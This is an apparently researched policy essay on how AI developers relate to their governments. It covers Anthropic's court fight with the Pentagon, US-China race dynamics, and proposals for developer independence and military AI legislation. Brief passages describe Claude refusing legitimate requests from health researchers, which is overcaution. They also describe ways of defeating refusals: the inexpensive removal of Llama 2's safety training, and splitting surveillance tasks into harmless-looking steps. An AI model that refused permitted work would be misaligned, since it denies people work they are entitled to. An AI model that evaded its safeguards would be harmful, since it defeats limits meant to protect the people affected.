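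A cautious company will probably remove more than it has to, since it could lose a contract over an error. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback* reported that Lin's ruling kept the ban lifted, which made the position sound safer than it is. Her ruling covers the Section 3252 designation and the broader orders, but it does not suspend the exclusion under Section 4713.

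Anthropic told Judge Lin that the full set of orders could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had already replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work at the Food and Drug Administration. But Lin's injunction blocked the most damaging orders within a month, and the company has grown very quickly since. On 19 November its shares closed their first day of trading 17% above the offer price, so investors evidently did not see the remaining exclusion as a serious threat.

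The next day Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. The shares fell back towards the offer price that morning, but new shares often swing widely, and the fall may have had little to do with his remark.

### What the courts have yet to decide

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November on the grounds that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). That argument is difficult to accept, because the majority's definition could apply to nearly every company that sells AI to the government.

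The court had not announced a decision by 3 December. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and Lotshaw (2026) reports in *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case* that the full court has just declined to revisit a ruling that let the administration expand fast-track deportations. That case may be a poor guide to this one, because four judges said new disclosures had made its facts out of date.

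Lin's ruling may also be appealed. The government had appealed her temporary March order to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Lin that the Pentagon retaliated, two appeals courts will have reached opposite conclusions from largely the same record, and the Supreme Court will have more reason to take the case.

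Neither case tested whether the Pentagon could force a developer to drop its limits. The judges also did not have to decide whether the surveillance Amodei feared would be legal.

Federal agencies other than the Pentagon can also use Section 4713. Suppliers must bring their challenges to the D.C. Circuit, so if the September ruling stands, its definition of "manipulate" will apply to all of them unless the Supreme Court overrules it or Congress rewrites the law.

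## How do ties between states and developers affect the race to general AI?

Close ties between developers and armed forces probably make the race to general AI more dangerous, because they give each country more reason to fear the other's progress. General AI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. US officials cite China as a reason to bring developers into military work. There is much weaker evidence that China's government has responded by doing the same, and it does not seem to be racing for general AI.

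### How precautions come to look like preparation

A security dilemma arises when a state takes a step for its own safety, a rival feels threatened and responds, and both end up less secure. Commercial AI is prone to this because the same model can defend a network or attack one, and outsiders rarely know which use a military intends. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles. Two governments can therefore easily disagree about who is ahead.

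A cautious PLA analyst who read OpenAI's partly blacked-out Pentagon contract would assume the worst about the missing parts. American officials reason similarly. Two House committees, for example, inferred from a few visits that there was a channel between Z.ai and a PLA cyber unit.

The American half of the cycle is well documented. In 2017 China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, warned about China's progress and called for closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American developers had to keep their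 lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Officials justified the ties in these terms, but they may also have had other motives.

The claim that China is reacting to American developers' ties with their government is mostly assertion. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Xi told a party study session in 2018 to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". That shows ambition, but not fear of American developers. The PLA's office for finding commercial technology in Shenzhen resembles the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, but Chinese planners may simply have liked the idea. Military-civil fusion became a national strategy about a decade before OpenAI and Anthropic took on military work, so their contracts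 cannot have caused it. The contracts might have made it more urgent, but there is no good public evidence that they did.

Beijing's reaction to chip controls is easier to trace. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued its rule on rented computing power. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures that week, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Beijing was clearly reacting to Washington, but this was a trade dispute between governments and does not show Chinese developers moving closer to the PLA.

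Rendall and colleagues worry that such a cycle could end in war. If one country believed that the other's AI would soon be able to find its missile submarines, it might be quicker to attack in a crisis. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, thinks countermeasures would defeat even a very advanced AI, but a government could still act on a mistaken fear. Sarah Kreps disagrees with the whole argument, writing in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable.

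### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) use a small mathematical model to study the pressure to cut corners on safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI does not work as intended, it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

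Enmity measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity. At enmity 0, the team does not care who wins, and at enmity 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety is the smaller of 1 and its lead divided by the enmity:

*safety = min(1, lead ÷ enmity)*

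The formula follows from the second team's choice. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and the enmity 0.5, so the leader's safety is 0.4. To overtake, the second team has to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, which gives it a slightly less than 20% chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, so the second team gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, overtaking would be worth almost 0.3 and standing back only 0.25, so the second team would cut its safety and win. The highest safety the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

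When enmity is 1, the second team gets nothing from the leader's success, so it will take any chance of winning. The leader has to cut its safety to 0.2, where the second team could overtake it only by taking no precautions at all, which would guarantee a disaster. The leader's cut raises the chance of disaster to 80%, although neither team's capability has changed.

The model also gives the average risk before anyone's capability is settled. The figures below come from its formulas and assume that capability, like safety, ranges from 0 to 1.

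| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row of the table, the race is safest when teams know neither their own strength nor how close their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take risks.

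### What state ties would change

A government can widen its developers' lead, for instance by restricting the rival's access to chips. In the model, a wider lead makes the leader safer. Doubling it to 0.4 at enmity 0.5 would double safety to 0.8, which may be the best argument for chip controls for someone worried about accidents. But the leader's safety depends on its lead over the team in second place, and for a leading US developer that is usually another American company. Holding back DeepSeek does little to let OpenAI slow down if Anthropic is a few weeks behind.

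Military ties between states and developers probably raise enmity, because a state that regards the winning company as part of its rival's armed forces may treat losing the race as a military defeat rather than a commercial loss. A Chinese official would have less reason to see it that way if US developers sold nothing to the Pentagon, but would still expect Washington to use a powerful American model.

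The effect of secrecy is harder to predict. Classified work hides a team's capability, which is an advantage in the model, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. Real governments may also react less calmly to uncertainty than the model's teams do, and assume that a secret programme is ahead. At present the public knows a good deal about relative capability, because Chinese developers publish their models' weights and government institutes publish test results.

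The risk also depends on the number of teams. It should fall if five competing companies merged into two national projects, unless the merger also raised enmity. In the last column of the table, five teams at enmity 0.5 and two teams at enmity 1 face the same 67% risk. The possibility of greater enmity is a weakness in the case for a single government project that its supporters seldom discuss.

These percentages are not forecasts. A lead of 0.2 does not correspond to any number of months or chips, and the model leaves out a great deal. It has one finish line and one winner. The second team cannot copy the leader, as Chinese developers do through distillation, and nobody can sabotage a rival, start a war or sign an agreement. In the model, precautions only slow a team down, but in reality customers may refuse to buy an unreliable AI system. In *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the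 paper, a reader suggested adding a government regulator. This would be useful because the model treats each team as a single actor, while a real developer and its government can want different things.

### Is China racing for general AI?

Beijing's main AI policy is about adoption. The AI Plus plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025, aims to spread AI through industry, public services and consumer products. Its target is more than 70% penetration for AI devices and agents by 2027. According to Transformer, the plan does not mention general AI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 does mention general AI, but it includes only a pledge to "explore development paths" for it. China's top economic planning agency compares AI to the steam engine and electricity, which spread over decades.

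Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China was not racing for general AI. They wrote that most of Beijing's influential advisers considered today's methods promising but probably not enough to achieve it, and they saw no sign of a crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. In their view, the real race is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese general AI to argue against regulation. The publication Transformer reaches similar conclusions, but it draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it does not independently confirm their argument.

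Like their American rivals, the heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all said they want to build general AI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the eventual goal was superintelligence. Chinese companies spend much less, however. Transformer reports that Z.ai had raised about $2 billion in total, including its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to general AI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, thinks a system needs a body and experience of the physical world.

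Beijing refused most of the Nvidia H200 chips that its developers wanted, which is perhaps the best evidence of its priorities. If the government expected general AI within two years and thought the first country to build it would dominate the world, it would surely have let the chips in. The decision makes more sense if Beijing expects a longer contest in which self-reliance matters more than speed.

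A secret project is still possible, but one large enough to compete at the frontier would need many thousands of advanced chips and most of China's best researchers, so it would be hard to hide. Beijing could also change its mind. Rendall and colleagues think China is not yet determined to race to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it. Others reply that China would race whatever the United States did, which *counter considerations on ai arms races* describes as a common claim. The record so far does not support that claim, because Beijing has watched several years of American racing without starting a crash programme of its own.

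A country can also reach general AI soon after the winner without trying to be first. China's best models are only months behind, so it might get general AI from its private developers even if the state never made it a goal.

### Inventing a technology or spreading it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that using a technology widely matters more than inventing it first. His *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) studies earlier industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, the United States became the leading economic power even though Germany led in chemicals. Ding credits this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through many American industries, helped by a large number of ordinary mechanical engineers. His explanation differs from the usual account, in which a country rises by dominating the newest industries.

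If Ding is right, AI Plus is a more sensible route to power than a race for general AI. But he doubts that China is good at getting businesses to adopt new technology. He has found that China scores much higher on research and invention than on how widely its businesses use new technology. AI Plus may be an attempt to fix that weakness, so the plan does not prove that China has an advantage in adoption.

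The argument also applies to armed forces. The Pentagon official got far more done with Claude at home than on government systems, so the American lead in AI was of little benefit to the official at work.

The main objection is that general AI might be unlike electricity. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because people had to redesign the buildings and learn new skills. A system that can do most intellectual work might do much of the redesign itself, so the country that built it first could also be the first to use it widely. Ding's history is a good guide if general AI arrives gradually and needs much human help, but a poor one if AI quickly starts to improve itself.

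### Does fusion help China and independence hurt the United States?

The evidence on adoption, staff, money and trust mostly contradicts the idea that China can order its companies to serve the military while American companies argue about terms. Supporters of closer ties in Washington often assume that it can.

**Speed of adoption.** The PLA can install an open-weight model the day it appears because developers publish their weights. That is a commercial decision and has little to do with military-civil fusion, whose own licensing system is much slower. The Pentagon lost months replacing Claude because it had relied on a company that could refuse, and the setback would have been much worse if a single developer had been far ahead of the others.

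China's travel restrictions may drive away some of its already scarce researchers. American developers have the advantage of recruiting worldwide, but some of their staff have resigned over military work. Closer ties to the Pentagon could therefore weaken this advantage, which the Pentagon also depends on.

Anthropic raised about ten times as much in one share sale as China put into its national AI investment fund. Chinese state banks can lend on a larger scale, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion). But loans have to be repaid, and a state bank may be less willing than a stock-market investor to bet on a distant goal such as general AI.

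**Trust.** Chinese companies labeled as part of military-civil fusion have lost American suppliers and investors, even when the companies had no proven military ties. Releasing models with open weights partly makes up for this abroad. American companies have a milder version of the problem when foreign customers see them working for the Pentagon. Anthropic's refusal might reassure those customers, but its dispute with the government also alarmed some of its American customers, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

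China's military-civil fusion looks more like an effort to make up for what the country lacks than a source of strength. The independence of US developers sometimes slows the Pentagon, but it also helps the developers attract the people and money that put them ahead.

### Who benefits from the race argument?

For years, companies have cited the race with China to sell to the military. According to the New Yorker, as reported by Transformer, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in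 2024, and Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022. The timing does not prove that the warnings led to this funding, since the technology was also improving quickly.

AI companies and investors also cite competition with China when they argue against regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests for powerful models. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in a request for looser copyright rules. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected any "globalist regulation" that might stifle the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

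Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that Altman and Dario Amodei both say a more democratic world depends on democracies building general AI before authoritarian states do. This argument may serve their own interests, but that does not make it wrong. Someone who accepts it and believes China would carry on regardless has a serious reason to oppose a pause by the United States alone.

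One objection to calling this a race is that it has no clear end. Biden's officials wanted to reach general AI first. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that it was close but still spoke of a race, and they redefined winning as having the world run on American technology. Two critics of the metaphor add in Lawfare that AI knowledge leaks so quickly that racing ahead often speeds up competitors. Their point is supported by ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese developers would be more than a year behind if they could not follow US developers so closely.

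Leaks also weaken the usual objection to a pause, which is that China would take the lead if the United States paused for a year, since the best Chinese models are less than a year behind. Developers who learn by copying would have less to copy once they caught up, and would probably slow down. It is uncertain how much they would slow, and a long American pause would still be risky. A pause that both countries could verify would avoid this problem, but the two governments are nowhere near agreeing to one.

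### The US-China AI dialogue

At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In Washington that September, they added a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical, but the American text calls the technology "super intelligence" and promises another exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text calls it AI and says "in November 2026".

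Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

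Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggests that a likely trigger for using a US-China incident channel would be an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. He told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring developers to report serious incidents. This is one way closer ties between a state and its developers could make the race safer, because a government can only warn the other about incidents it knows of. The White House accord that US developers signed in September is voluntary, so Washington may have to rely on their goodwill for such reports.

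The channel might also suit the race model better than wider exchanges would. A warning about an accident can build trust without revealing much about who is ahead. Sharing test methods is riskier, because results could show each side how close its rival is.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement. Xi and Biden had reached a narrower understanding in 2024 about the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether officials also held a session of the AI dialogue in November. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

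No written statement from the talks mentions the Shenzhen understanding, according to VOA. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warned VOA that commanders under pressure may come to depend on a machine's advice. An officer who approves every strike the software recommends would still meet the terms Bessent described.

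## Can an AI developer be separated from its government?

A developer is separate from its government to the extent that it can decide what to build, sell and refuse without the government's consent. American developers are much more separate than Chinese ones, mainly because they can sue their government. No developer can be completely separate, because every company needs some government's permission to operate.

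### Anthropic and DeepSeek compared

The comparison below covers one developer from each country. The entries for DeepSeek are less certain because disputes between Chinese companies and officials rarely become public.

| Channel | Could Anthropic say no, and at what cost? | Who would decide? | Could DeepSeek say no, and at what cost? | Who would decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Yes. It can raise money from private investors instead | Its board and shareholders | Perhaps. It began with its founder's money, but refusing a golden share could anger regulators | Officials, in private |
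| Revenue | Yes. Government work is under 1% of its revenue | The company | Yes, as far as outsiders know. It has no publicly known PLA contract to lose | The company |
| Chips and energy | Partly. Its main cloud suppliers are also Pentagon contractors | Officials, then the courts | No. It needs Washington's permission to buy the best legal chips and Beijing's to import them | Officials in both capitals |
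| Law | Yes, by suing, though it may lose business while it waits | Federal courts | Only by bargaining or complaining | The agency that made the demand, or a more senior official |
| Personnel | Yes. It picks its managers, and its staff can quit | The company and its staff | Partly. It picks its managers, but some staff may need approval to travel | The company, and officials for travel |
| Security and secrecy | Yes, by giving up classified work | Officials, who grant the clearances | It has no clear right to refuse an intelligence agency | The agency |
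| Use of the product | Only before delivery. It can withhold a new model but cannot watch a classified one | The Pentagon, on its own networks | No, once it has published the weights | Whoever runs the model |

The companies differ most in who settles their disputes with government. Anthropic has taken the US government to court twice and won once, while DeepSeek could only hope that a senior official would overrule a junior one. The companies are most alike in that neither can supervise a military that runs its model on a closed network.

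Chinese developers have to satisfy two governments to get chips. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that by 11 May the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, but that none had shipped.

An American company's legal rights also make it look freer than it is. In Lau and colleagues' account, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November over a scandal involving a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. The board said it did not intend to bring him back, but reinstated him within days, after Trump and the vice president pressed its directors. Trump had no legal say in the appointment, but Nvidia had good reason to please him because it needs export licences.

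People also move between the Pentagon and the developers. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's strategic initiatives on national security, was deputy chief of staff to the defence secretary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Someone with that background can tell a developer what the military needs, but may also find its requests more reasonable than an outsider would.

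### Refusing the work or limiting it by contract

The simplest strategy is not to sell to the armed forces. Withdrawing from Maven kept Google out of weapons work for several years, but the Pentagon got its software anyway. Refusing therefore protects a company's independence more than it restrains the military. It has also become more expensive, since an appeals court has let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from defence work for refusing a contract term.

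A developer that wants a military contract can try to write limits into it. On 8 July, OpenAI said its Pentagon contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast. This statement sounds firmer than the published part of the contract, where the limit on autonomous weapons depends on what the law and Pentagon policy require.

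On 5 June Trump told the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, within 90 days and to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Unless OpenAI is right that its contract locks in the old rules, a new directive that requires less human control could loosen the contract's limit without renegotiation.

### Limits trained into the model

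A developer can instead train a model to refuse certain requests, so the limit works even on a network the developer cannot monitor. Claude refused requests from government health researchers because of this kind of training, and the Pentagon's interest in "minimal refusal rates" suggests it takes such refusals seriously.

A model often cannot determine the purpose of a request. An analyst who asks it to match two lists of phone locations might be looking for a kidnapped child or for a protester's friends. An agency that wanted to track protesters could split the job into steps that each look harmless. Stricter training would catch more of these steps but also block more legitimate work, as it did with the health researchers.

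Anyone who holds the weights can also train the refusals away. In 2023 the research group Palisade removed most of the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. The Pentagon cannot normally do this to a closed model, so it has to persuade the developer or find another supplier. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it easier to switch suppliers, because the court treated training a model to refuse as a way of manipulating the product. Under that reasoning, a more reliable limit gives the Pentagon stronger grounds for excluding the company that trained it into the model.

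### Moving abroad

A government may keep most of its influence over a company that moves abroad. After Manus moved to Singapore, Beijing still stopped its sale to Meta. An American developer that left would probably still have American founders and investors, and it would need US licences for its best chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the states controlling chip exports could withhold the best chips from any country that tried to become a haven for AI developers.

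The company would also come under a new government, with its own intelligence agencies and emergency laws. A small country might ask less of a developer than the United States does, but it would be less able to protect the company from American or Chinese pressure.

### What happened to Llama

On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had turned Meta's Llama into a military tool called ChatBIT. According to the report, which the Ghanaian Times carried as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, six researchers had described the tool in a paper that June, and two of their three institutions belonged to the PLA's main research body, the Academy of Military Science. The researchers had started from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an older model, and added their own parameters.

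The researchers meant ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence and to answer questions that would help officers make operational decisions. They claimed it beat some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this. Reuters could not confirm what the tool could do. The researchers had used only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, and a Meta research executive doubted that so little data could achieve much. Reuters also found a paper by two researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC, who had used Llama 2 to work on jamming strategies for aircraft.

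Meta's licence for Llama forbade military use, as The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* reports. Meta said that any PLA use was unauthorised, but it could do little more. Within days it opened Llama to US defence agencies.

The case is weak evidence that Llama made the PLA more capable, since nobody has shown that a military unit used ChatBIT. It is much better evidence of how little control Meta had over the use of Llama. Because the researchers ran the model on their own computers, Meta had no account to close and no record of what they asked. Meta learned about ChatBIT because the researchers published a paper, which a secret programme would not do.

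That meant Meta could enforce its licence only by suing. It had little reason to expect a Chinese court to order a PLA academy to delete a model, and an American court has no practical way to enforce such an order in Beijing.

Publishing a model's weights also weakens the developer's control over how its own government uses the model. If the Pentagon downloaded the model and ignored its licence, the developer could sue, but US law normally entitles a copyright owner to money from the government, not an order to stop. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights at all.

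William Hannas of Georgetown's CSET gave Reuters a different reason for thinking China could not be kept away from American AI. He said China's best scientists collaborate too closely with American ones (quoted in Profit's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). If he is right, a developer that keeps its weights private still loses some control through its research.

Open weights give a developer some protection, because officials have little reason to pressure a company for something they can download. Open release also prevents any one government from keeping the model to itself. But the protection covers only models already released, and the developer still needs chips, staff and official tolerance to build the next one.

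### Trusts and special ownership

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google, they obtained a ban on military use that did not last. They spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give them more independence, but the talks ended without one in 2021. Google now sells DeepMind's Gemini models to the Pentagon for classified work. A parent company can abandon a promise to its subsidiary unless someone outside can enforce it.

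Anthropic and OpenAI tried to build protection into how they are governed. Anthropic created a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to choose a majority of its directors. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring left a nonprofit foundation with the power to appoint its board. These arrangements can help directors put a principle ahead of profit, which may be useful when a government threatens a company's revenue and investors want it to give in. However, there is no public evidence that Anthropic's trust decided how the company answered the Pentagon.

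Trusts and foundations offer little defence against the law. A trustee has to obey a Defense Production Act order just as an ordinary director does. OpenAI's foundation also did not prevent the company from accepting the "all lawful purposes" clause, and the foundation's members may well have agreed with the clause.

### A CERN or an Intelsat for AI

Several countries could own a developer together, so that none could direct it alone. Many proposals cite CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Its members share the cost of particle accelerators that few of them would pay for alone, and its founding treaty bars it from military work and requires it to make its results public.

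Proposals for a "CERN for AI" vary widely. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes versions that would supply computing power to any large project, apply AI to public goods such as clean energy, or study how to control AI systems. It argues that an international project would have fewer legitimacy problems, especially if democratic governments from every region took part. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) had already proposed a safety laboratory with its own engineers and computing power, which would get access to models through agreements with developers.

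A joint laboratory that studies safety or clean energy would leave OpenAI and Alibaba as close to their governments as they are now. To change that, a joint project would have to build the most capable models itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* explores such a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading Western companies. It calls a joint project with China "neither feasible nor desirable", so its version would tie developers to an alliance instead of a single government.

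Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues for a different precedent, because general AI would probably have mainly commercial uses. The United States and its partners founded Intelsat in 1964 to build a global communications satellite system. Each member's votes depended on its investment, and the American share began at about 61%. The Soviet Union stayed out and later set up a rival organisation.

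In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill developed this idea in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. A small group of democracies would found the project, with the United States holding 52% of the votes, and would ban frontier training outside it. He thinks most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on general AI and making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

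A 52% share would let Washington win any vote that needed only a simple majority. It might not need the votes, because in the case of satellites the United States also had power through its control of the rockets. When France and West Germany wanted to launch their Symphonie satellites in the 1970s, Washington refused to let them use the satellites commercially in competition with Intelsat. Europe then built its own rocket, Ariane. Export controls on chips could give Washington similar power over AI, and a European replacement for those chips would probably take many years.

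The host would also control the project's electricity and its foreign researchers' visas, and its police and soldiers could enter the building. A treaty can forbid them to enter but cannot physically stop them. MacAskill proposes dividing control of the computing power and the model weights among members. A host that seized its own data centre would have only part of what it needed, and the other members would at least know what it had done.

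### Bills that would limit the military directly

A statute can bind the armed forces no matter which company supplies the model, which would solve the problem that made Google's refusal ineffective. Members of Congress introduced many such bills in 2026, but none had become law by early December.

Senator Elissa Slotkin was among the first lawmakers to propose limits on the Pentagon's use of AI. According to her *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026), her bill would ban the Pentagon from using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons, and from killing with autonomous weapons without human authorisation. Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reported that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand followed in June with a bill that had no co-sponsors when she announced it.

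The proposal that has advanced furthest is a bill from Chris Coons and Jack Reed, two senior Democrats. According to Senator Coons' *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), it would require that operators be able to monitor an autonomous system and switch it off. It would also direct the Pentagon to use AI as much as possible, which helps explain why Republicans on the Armed Services Committee agreed to include much of the text in the annual defence bill.

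The House has a stricter bill on targeting. For five years, commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, except in missile defence, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

| Bill | Main limits | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate defence bill | Human judgement over lethal force, no AI decision to launch nuclear weapons, some limits on domestic surveillance | Approved in committee in June, stalled in the full Senate |
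| House defence bill | Tells the Pentagon to update its own policy | Passed by the House in July |
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Bans on spying, nuclear launch and unauthorised autonomous killing | Introduced in March |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Similar limits, and no AI in nuclear targeting | Introduced in June |
| Responsible AI Defense Act (Coons and Reed) | Human control and testing of autonomous systems, no mass domestic surveillance | Largely absorbed into the Senate defence bill |
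| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act | Human oversight of lethal force, checks on AI-generated targets | Introduced in the House in July |
| Government Surveillance Reform Act | Closes loopholes that let agencies avoid warrants | Sent to the Senate Judiciary Committee in March |
| Surveillance Accountability Act | Probable cause before federal police open Americans' private data | In the House Judiciary Committee since April |

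Senators Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff also introduced bills on autonomous weapons, and the Senate defence bill includes substantial parts of Kelly's, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

The defence bill is the most likely to pass, because Congress passes one almost every year. An attempt to bring the Senate version to the floor failed on 14 July, and committee staff have been negotiating a compromise with the House. If they do not finish by 3 January 2027, the bills expire and the work starts again under Democratic committee chairs (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026).

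Even if it became law, the Senate bill could fail. It would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that Directive 3000.09 already uses without clearly defining it. Liang reports that the bill is meant to make this standard more concrete by requiring ways to stop a system and records of how it selected targets. But the Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the systems work in realistic conditions, and the administration wants to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

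Surveillance is harder to legislate on. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the Senate bill would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States. Liang finds this ban less specific than the other Democratic proposals. A rule in a defence bill may also not apply to the FBI or the immigration agencies.

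Government agencies can still legally buy personal data from brokers, as Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) describes. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, sponsored by two Democrats and two Republicans, would close several such loopholes. Its supporters may have their best chance to pass it by March, when the government's authority to run Section 702, a major warrantless surveillance programme, expires. Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?* reports that some leading Democrats want to renew the programme before then, which would take away the reformers' leverage.

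Congress also has to find out whether the Pentagon obeys the law. A recent executive order requires companies with federal contracts to inform the White House of congressional inquiries about that work, according to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*. A developer that suspected a violation might hesitate to tell a committee if the White House would hear about it.

An American law would not bind China. In November the 128 countries in a UN weapons convention agreed to "elaborate" rules on autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States had proposed five more years of talks towards a non-binding agreement.

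### Is separation desirable?

People who distrust separation point out that voters can remove a president but not Dario Amodei or Sam Altman. If one developer were far ahead of the rest, its usage policy would determine which operations the armed forces could carry out with the best AI, and its directors might have foreign investors or eccentric views. OpenAI accepts part of this argument, saying in its July statement that a company's role is "to help inform those decisions, not make them alone".

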